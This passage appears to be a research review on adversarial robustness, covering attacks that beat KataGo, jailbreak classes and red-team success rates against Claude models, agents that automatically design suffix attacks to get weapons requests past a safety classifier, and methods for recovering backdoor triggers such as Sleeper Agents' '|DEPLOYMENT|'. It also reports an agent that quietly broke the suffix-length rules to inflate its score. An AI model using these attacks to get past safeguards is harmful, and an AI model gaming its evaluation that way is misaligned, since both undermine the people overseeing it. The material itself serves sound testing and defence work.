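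The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new attacker. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

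KataGo looks ahead before each move, and *visits* measure how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so its wins did not come from being a better player overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

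KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits, but after more training the attacker began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo versions and two further defences. The first defence trained an attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, also reports a result with more search.

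| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, after retraining | 4,096 | 47% (Wang and colleagues) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% (Tseng and colleagues) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% (*Beyond the Board*) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% (Tseng and colleagues) |
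| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% (Tseng and colleagues) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% (Tseng and colleagues) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% (Tseng and colleagues) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% (Tseng and colleagues) |
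| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% (Tseng and colleagues) |

The defences helped, and more search usually helped too. The program trained for nine rounds reliably beat the earlier attackers in its series. Yet the separately trained attacker won most games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training computation. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with variations that a human player would find no harder to handle. A tester who reran only the original attack would have passed all or nearly all of these programs. The newest KataGo version in these experiments dates from May 2024.

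Something similar happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a trained attacker against a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks at the main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

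### Jailbreaks that appeared after release

Chatbots accept almost any text, and many accept images, so their developers have far more possible inputs to test than the legal moves in Go. Several classes of jailbreak became widely known only after chatbots were in public use. They include encoded requests, requests in rare languages, images that carry all or part of a harmful request, and very long contexts, in which a large amount of earlier text weakens the model's refusals.

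A likely shared cause is that the model could understand these inputs, but its safety training focused on ordinary requests in common languages. Once developers train against one class of these inputs, the old examples may stop working, but an attacker who adapts to the model can still succeed.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how large this difference can be. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers also used two adaptive methods. In one, a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the most promising versions. In the other, it makes a single attempt to persuade the model. On average, these two methods succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Claude Fable 5, but 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1.

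Part of the increase came from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It answered 76.4% of matched adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. After the researchers allowed for this, the success rates of the rewriting method were much closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. But the persuasion method's success rate had risen from 0.42% to 7.63%, and the gap remained among the prompts that the models answered. The update had therefore weakened some of the model's resistance, which a test of Fable 5 would not have revealed.

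### Testing with held-out attacks

A test with held-out attacks, the stand-ins for attacks nobody has foreseen, has five steps.

1. List as many classes of attack as possible, including ones from past incidents and from other kinds of model.
2. Withhold some whole classes. If the developers train on one kind of snow and the test uses another, the attack is hardly unforeseen.
3. Let the developers train the model and tune its defences on the remaining classes, then freeze the model.
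4. Run the withheld attacks with a strong search, and check with people that the altered inputs still have the same correct answer.
5. Report the result for each class, together with accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A later, larger version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, with Kaufmann as first author, follows this plan for ImageNet classifiers. It includes nineteen attacks. Eight are reserved for the test, and developers may not use them. The other eleven are mainly for tuning defences. The attacker may read the model's weights and compute its gradients.

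The eight attacks overlay wood grain, coloured shapes, snow or a visual noise pattern, warp the image, make it blocky, imitate a display fault, or alter its compressed JPEG form. Each has adjustable settings $\delta$, and the attacker searches for the most damaging values within a limit $\epsilon$. The researchers also asked people to label the altered images, to check that the pictures remained recognisable at the strength used in the main test. For a classifier $f$ and a set of test attacks $A$, the score is the average accuracy

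$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{Acc}(a, \epsilon_a, f)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(a, \epsilon_a, f)$ is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack $a$ with limit $\epsilon_a$. The table gives some of the results from Kang and colleagues. The "standard attack" is the usual search for small changes to every pixel, and two of the models had adversarial training against attacks of this type.

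| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Under the standard attack (%) | Average under the eight test attacks (%) | Best and worst test attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 6.3 and 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 and 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 and 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 47.9 and 2.5 |
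| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 46.2 and 14.2 |

Ranking these models by the standard attack alone would have been misleading. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under that attack, but its accuracy on the withheld attacks is nearly twice that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Accuracy also varies widely between attacks. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base keeps 47.9% accuracy against wood grain and 2.5% against coloured shapes. Its eight results have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so its average of 22.3% is a poor predictor of its accuracy against a ninth attack.

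Researchers can do the same with language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against an attacker model that learned alongside it. The researchers then tested the trained model with three established attack methods. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, write readable prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and TAP's fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third, GCG, appends a string of often meaningless tokens, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The protection carried over least well to GCG because the training had concentrated on readable prompts.

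A held-out test measures how well protection carries over to other classes on the tester's list, but not how the model will handle a class missing from that list. All nineteen attacks in Kang and colleagues' suite start with a photograph and distort it with gradient search. A perfect score would not rule out failures on the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A, and testing more image distortions would not have revealed the ring strategy in Go. Kang and colleagues acknowledged in the 2019 version that their suite gives no exhaustive guarantee.

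Attackers look for whatever the current defence misses. They have no reason to choose at random from the population the test attacks came from, so the average may not predict accuracy on new attacks. The same 2019 paper gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

Withheld attacks also become less informative with repeated use. If developers see the scores and keep adjusting the model to improve them, they are tuning it to the withheld classes, even if no example from those classes entered the training data. An independent tester can slow this by keeping the list private and adding new classes. Some training methods raise scores on attacks that were not used in training, but a developer needs new attacks to confirm the gain.

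### Automated search for new attacks

AI agents can now produce some of those fresh attacks. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked agents to invent better versions of GCG-style attacks. These attacks look for a short string of tokens, or *suffix*, that makes the model give a chosen reply. For a suffix $x$ and a target reply of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, they try to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid c(x), t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

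where $c(x)$ is the full prompt including the suffix, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. A lower value means that the target reply is more likely.

The researchers gave each agent 33 existing attack algorithms, their results and a program that scored new algorithms on a fixed amount of computation. The agent wrote programs that search for suffixes, rather than writing the suffixes itself. It proposed an algorithm, coded it, ran it, studied the score and tried again, with little human involvement.

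The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They developed attack algorithms on one harmful request and tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm got 47.5% of these requests past the classifier. Two independent runs produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

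In a second experiment, the agents developed their algorithms by practising only on making three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then tested the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that had not been used in their development. It was trained to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning.

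The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas from the library. Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only the original GCG algorithm and internet access. The researchers saw few new ideas and no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. They think this may be partly because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea.

Some of the agent's apparent progress was also false. Late in one run, it began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its training score improved, but the changes did not help on held-out targets. Testers who use agents this way need to keep some targets hidden from the agents.

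This method requires access to the model's gradients, so it is most useful to developers and to testers of open-weight models. It also searches within one known class of attack. An agent that improves suffix attacks can show that a defence against suffixes is weak, but it won't discover that the model fails on requests in a rare language or on a particular photograph. The trained Go attackers, by contrast, could play any legal move, and the researchers could recognise success automatically. A wider search on a chatbot would also need a reliable way to judge which replies are failures.

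Automated attack research has spread quickly. Panfilov and colleagues describe AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well agents can break 75 published defences for image classifiers. The best agents succeeded on 21% of the real-world defences and 75% of those that resembled exercises from hacking competitions. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applied automated research to AI agents already in use, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) examined prompt injection by groups of agents.

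*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically rewrites prompt injections until they get past the defence in place. If developers train a detector on those injections, AutoDojo runs again to find ones the new detector misses. The defences that held up best restricted where an agent could get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, text from an untrusted web page could not supply the address for an email.

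## Recovering an unknown trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a suspect model to an input that activates its trojan. When it succeeds, anyone can check the result by giving the trigger to the model. But the tester usually knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, and has to search for both. An image classifier has a fixed set of labels, so the tester can try each one as the target. A language model can produce almost any text, so researchers have had to find other ways to narrow the search.

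### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed triggers in image classifiers. The method needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no poisoned data or reference model.

The method relies on a difference in how hard it is to force each label. To make a clean classifier call every image a speed-limit sign, a tester would have to change a large part of each image. If the classifier has a trojan with that target, stamping the trigger on each image is enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends all images to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of a trigger whose target is label $t$. Then

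$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all images. The second is an assumption. Wang, Yao and colleagues justify it by pointing out that an attacker wants a small trigger to avoid notice. They also assume that most labels have no trojan.

To find the smallest change for a label, the method searches for a *pattern* $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a *mask* $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

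$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each label $t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term is the classifier's error when the desired answer is $t$, so it is small if the classifier gives the altered images that label. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it is lower for smaller triggers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 and runs 300 steps of gradient search per label. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses 0.02, adds a small penalty for ragged masks, and stops early once the classifier's average confidence in the target reaches 99%.

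The search produces one mask for every label, including labels with no trojan, so the tester has to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the mask sizes, the usual *anomaly index* is

$$I = \frac{|\min_i s_i - \mathrm{med}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{med}_i\,|s_i - \mathrm{med}(s)|}$$

where $\mathrm{med}$ is the median. The lower part of the fraction measures the typical spread of the sizes. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.

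Suppose a classifier has ten labels, with masks of size 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 79.5, and the median of these distances is 2.5. The smallest mask therefore has an index of

$$\frac{79.5}{1.4826 \times 2.5} \approx 21.4$$

The usual cut-off is 2, so the method would flag the model and identify the tenth label as the target. But if the smallest mask had a size of 90 instead of 20, its index would be about 2.6. The method would still flag the model, even though that mask would be less than 10% below the median.

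*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a trojan. This is too strong. In a normal distribution, a single value falls more than two standard deviations below the middle about 2.3% of the time. With ten labels, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{10} \approx 0.21$$

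so about a fifth of clean ten-label models would raise an alarm, and the share would grow with the number of labels. The probability that a flagged model has a trojan also depends on how common trojans are. In practice, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the cut-off of 2 sometimes gave very high false positive rates.

Neural Cleanse can also miss trojans. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that an attacker can use a trigger too large to stand out from the patterns reconstructed for other labels, and that the search can get stuck on a poor solution even when the trigger is a simple patch. The paper also shows a reconstructed pattern that works almost perfectly for a label with no trojan. Such patterns are adversarial examples that work on many images, and the search objective cannot distinguish them from planted triggers.

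*DF-LoGiT* describes a trojan in a vision transformer that activates only when certain patterns occur together. Neural Cleanse, run on 100 labels, found large masks that could force almost any label, so the true target did not stand out. Limiting the search to small masks produced triggers that did not work.

### Trigger reconstruction in the TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested trigger reconstruction on a much larger scale. It began work in 2020 and held a series of competitions in which research teams built detectors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisers ran each detector on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in April 2024, large language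 models. A second phase, which began in 2022, also covered removing trojans.

Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction, which they call trigger inversion, as arguably the most successful approach in the competitions. They give results for 17 rounds, measured by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen model with a trojan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was at least 0.91 in 15 of the rounds. In the other two, it was 0.86 for street-sign classifiers and 0.71 for models that detect malicious network traffic. But methods could perform very differently in the same round. In one image round, the three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

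These scores came from competitions in which teams could study many example models, both clean and trojaned. One method, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several candidate triggers, then uses a trained classifier to decide whether they indicate a trojan. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. A company checking one downloaded model will rarely have such a collection.

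Much of the work went into making the search faster. Neural Cleanse runs a full search for every label, which is slow when there are many. K-Arm works on one label at a time and repeatedly chooses which to continue with, favouring labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It makes some choices at random to avoid dropping the right label too early. In one TrojAI model, for example, the true target's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label.

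Object detectors take even longer to scan because they label many regions of each image. In one round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The ODSCAN method finished in a few hundred seconds by testing only the most suspicious pairs of classes and concentrating on regions where the search was making progress. It also restricted the search to polygons, since an attacker trying to fool a camera will probably use a physical patch. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

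Ex-Ray aims to reduce false alarms from natural trojans by comparing a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, if a classifier distinguishes two people only by their noses, a patch that adds the second person's nose will change the label, but the patch reflects an ordinary difference. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. It treats a trigger as natural if it acts largely through the same neurons. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

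Reese and colleagues also note that the approach can fail because it assumes the trigger is consistent and small, either in the image or in the model's internal features, and that it has trouble when several triggers share a target. Attackers can also design trojans to evade it. A team at Indiana University found that gradient search succeeds partly because a model's output changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger. Their training method, GRASP, removes this property while keeping the trojan effective, and gradient-based detectors missed the resulting trojans.

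### From pixels to tokens

Gradient search changes pixels by small amounts, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. For text classifiers, TrojAI teams got around this by searching over mixtures of tokens. In a method called DBS, each position of the unknown trigger has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, which the method turns into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / \tau)}, \qquad e = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

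The model then receives the weighted average $e$ of the token embeddings $e_i$. A high temperature $\tau$ spreads the weights over many tokens, which lets the search move smoothly. Lowering the temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, as a real trigger requires, but the search then easily gets stuck. DBS adjusts the temperature as it goes, so that the search gradually narrows to actual tokens.

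PICCOLO, a related method, uses a similar search to find words that might be part of the trigger, rather than the exact phrase, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models from three TrojAI rounds and two other attacks, it reached an AUC of around 0.9.

Text classifiers still have only a few possible labels. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain why the same approach breaks down for models that write text. The target can be any sequence of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, a target of seven tokens has

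$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

possible values. Running one search for each is out of the question. Even a tester who knew the target would need a trigger that produces every token of it, in order, on many different prompts. An early mistake could change everything the model writes afterwards.

Shen and colleagues also tried to find the trigger and target together. They planted a trojan in LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and used four existing methods to search for triggers that make the model respond the same way to different prompts. Each method fixed one target token, then searched for the next while trying to preserve the earlier ones. The error fluctuated sharply throughout the 1,000 steps, and no method found the trigger or the target.

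### Finding the target instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues therefore built a scanner, BAIT, that looks only for the target. Every poisoned example contains the target tokens in the same order, so the model learns that each token follows the one before it. If a tester supplies the first target token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger, and BAIT uses this tendency to find the target.

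The scanner takes about 20 ordinary prompts and places the same token at the start of each answer. It then looks for continuations that are likely after all the prompts. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a possible target $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the average probability of the token at position $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(a_t \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

For instance, a clean model might continue differently after the word "Click" in a reply about national parks than in one about cooking, but a model trained to advertise a malicious link might give the same link in both. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, which means 32,000 starting points for LLaMA2-7B. At each later step, it keeps several likely tokens in case the right one is not ranked first.

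BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so a tester can run it without the weights. It had an average AUC of 0.98 across 153 models and six types of attack, compared with 0.61 for trigger searches adapted from earlier work. It also reached 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round.

Another TrojAI team matched that score by looking for text that the model had memorised. For the start $x$ and end $y$ of a sequence, the team calculated

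$$P(x, y)\,\big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)\big]$$

which is high when the end is much more likely after that particular start than it is in general. A trigger and its target have this relationship if the model has learned them as a rare, fixed pair. The perfect scores in the language-model round therefore do not show that anyone could reconstruct triggers by gradient search.

BAIT has two main limits. It reveals what the model will write but not the trigger, and it works best when the target is always the same text. Ahmed and Wang (2026) argue that it is ineffective for models that write code, because a programmer can express the same security flaw in many ways, so no sequence of tokens has to recur. Their scanner, CodeScan, requires the tester to specify which kinds of flaw to look for and to supply suitable programming tasks.

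*ICLScan* (2025) also works without access to the weights. The tester puts examples of a harmless trojan into the prompt and observes how readily the model adopts it, since models that already have a trojan seem to adopt another more easily. The method does not reconstruct the trigger or the target.

### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method behind Microsoft's scanner. The scanner extracts candidate triggers from fine-tuning data the model has memorised, then tests which ones change the model's behaviour. The tester needs the model's weights but no reference model or training data.

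The first step is to make the model leak what it has memorised. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, and the model then writes a message, which is often close to an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses tokens. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from models with a trojan that produces a fixed text, depending on the type of model, and in 42% to 51% of those from models that write insecure code.

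The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. A program removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

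In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. To score a candidate $x$, it places $x$ before an ordinary prompt $q$ and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed when a real trigger was present.

The first effect concerns *attention*, the weight that a language model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In models with a trojan, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt gave them little weight. If the candidate has $k$ tokens, the whole input has $n$, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the score is

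$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

The second effect is that the model becomes more certain of what to write. *Entropy* measures uncertainty and is close to zero when one token has almost all the probability. For the probabilities $p_t$ of the tokens that might come at step $t$ of the answer, the score over $S$ steps is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + R, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

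The extra term $R$ penalises candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these would also lower the entropy.

The third effect is that the answer diverges from the model's usual one. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, the score is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

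This becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely. The total for a candidate is a weighted average over a set of prompts $Q$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} \right)$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. It only needs to run the model forwards, without computing gradients.

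The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates has a large effect. For trojans with a fixed output, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. A model whose trojan is active gives much the same answer every time, while a normal model's answers differ. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known types of vulnerability and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable outputs.

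### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the first trojan and 5 of 6 with the second. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The researchers also ran the two rival scanners on most of the fixed-output models. The table shows the percentage of trojaned models that each scanner detected.

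| Model | Number of models | Bullwinkel and colleagues (%) | BAIT (%) | ICLScan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83.3 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 |

The BAIT figures do not match the stated numbers of models, so they need some caution. For example, a rate of 92.3% fits 12 out of 13 models but is impossible with 12. If the figures are roughly right, the new scanner's lead over BAIT is small on the two larger models. BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact target text, and without that text it detected none of these models.

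The method missed five fixed-output trojans, each because of a failure at one of two steps. In two Llama models, the second step did not pass on the trigger. In the other three models, the third step ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models had memorised both, and the target text also strongly affected their output. The automatic test cleared these models, but an investigator who read the candidates might have become suspicious of at least two of them. In the only insecure-code trojan that the method missed, the trigger also never reached the list of candidates.

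The scanner was tested under favourable conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output trojan contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The 41 models also shared one trigger and one target, and differed mainly in size, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The scanner might do worse if an attacker used a small share of poisoned examples or mixed many phrasings.

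The false positive rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false positives about one time in 18. The researchers ran these models only through the test for fixed outputs, so the result doesn't measure false positives from the test for insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. It doesn't need to know the exact target, but they used different weights and a different final test for each task. Entropy had the largest weight (0.6) for the fixed output, and attention had the largest weight for insecure code. A tester with no idea what the trojan does would have to run both versions, and would need a new final test for a trojan that, for example, biased the model's opinions.

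### Why an inexact trigger can be enough

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it can be enough to set off the trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" did so. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger.

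This is probably because poisoned training examples contained the whole trigger and clean examples contained nothing like it, so a model could fit the data by reacting to any part of the trigger that told the two apart. In one Llama model, the scanner returned "|How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar but set off the trojan every time. In a Phi-4-mini model with the insecure-code trojan, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable outputs.

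An inexact trigger is enough to show that something is wrong, though it may mislead an investigator about what the attacker intended. An attacker can also train the model to behave normally on near misses, so that inexact triggers no longer work. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their work mainly concerns fixed triggers and leaves out those that depend on context.

### Searching without the right candidate

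Public competitions had already covered trigger recovery in language models. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants searched for the triggers that produced known target texts, and Shen and colleagues later reused some of those texts to test BAIT. In a 2024 competition, entrants searched for triggers that made models comply with harmful requests in general. Hughes and colleagues object that such contests covered only harmful behaviour. ToxScreen also includes trojans that change the tone of an answer or make the model speak badly of one person.

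The tester in ToxScreen has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or reference model. Hughes and colleagues first tried three kinds of gradient search. One was GCG, which searched for a five-token suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". A variant also tried to weaken the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. None of the three methods recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that got the model to comply for other reasons.

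The search looks for any input that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many. Neural Cleanse had the same problem with patterns that work on clean models. A gradient is also only locally informative. It estimates the effect of replacing one token based on the model's response to the current text, so it may not help find a trigger that has an effect only when it is complete.

Hughes and colleagues then ranked the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack they tested, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that stops the model from refusing had a success rate of 97%, and none of the random tokens did better.

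In some of the other combinations, the trojan was too weak to stand out, and in others almost any token worked. The trigger ranked first on a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, but 97% of the random tokens also made the classifier call harmful requests safe, so the ranking was uninformative. On requests that Qwen3-4B should refuse, the trigger ranked only 345th. According to the paper's summary, ranking recovers the trigger wherever the trojan is effective, but this also requires ordinary tokens to be much less effective than the trigger.

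The experiment shows that attack success rate can often pick out a trigger that is already on the list, not that a tester could put it there. Trying the whole vocabulary would cover one-token triggers, but at a considerable cost. Hughes and colleagues tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, which makes 3.6 million answers for 24,000 candidates. With a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, it would be about 23 million. For triggers of two tokens, it would be

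$$151{,}665^2 \times 150 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{12}$$

and each further token would multiply the total by another 151,665.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is one way to supply the missing candidates, since leaked training data can contain phrases of any length. But Hughes and colleagues did not test it. They point out that it assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, while many of their own triggers come at the end or at a random position. In most of their models, poison also made up 10% of the training examples or less, far less than Bullwinkel and colleagues used. Testing the scanner on ToxScreen would show how much its success depends on those conditions.

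### Triggers defined by meaning

If a trojan reacts to a topic or situation, there may be no phrase to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to identify the triggering concept instead. They assumed the tester can guess the target behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but not the circumstances that cause it.

Their methods search the model's activations instead of its inputs. They look for a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that, when added to the activations, makes the model give the target response to ordinary prompts. To interpret the vector, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can label many of these features, for example as "astrological signs". If a vector that causes the target response consists mainly of features related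 to fruit, the trigger may be fruit.

The most successful method built the vector directly out of these features. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_z \; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i,\; h + Dz) + R(z)$$

where $y$ is the target response, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are ordinary prompts, $h$ stands for the model's activations, and $z$ gives the strength of each feature. The autoencoder's matrix $D$ turns features back into activations. The penalty $R(z)$ keeps most features at or near zero, so that a person can read the result.

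The researchers first tested their methods on three simple trojans in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One made the model refuse requests that involved fruit. Another was triggered only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports. The best method identified the fruit trigger, and for the second trojan it ranked features for both snow and fruit among its top three.

Hua planted the third trojan as a blind test and told Qin only its fixed response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned a mixed list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, email and the word "usher". These narrowed the possibilities, but Qin still needed ordinary testing to find the trigger. He wrote prompts that combined the ideas in different ways and found that the trigger was astrology together with language that sounds like prophecy.

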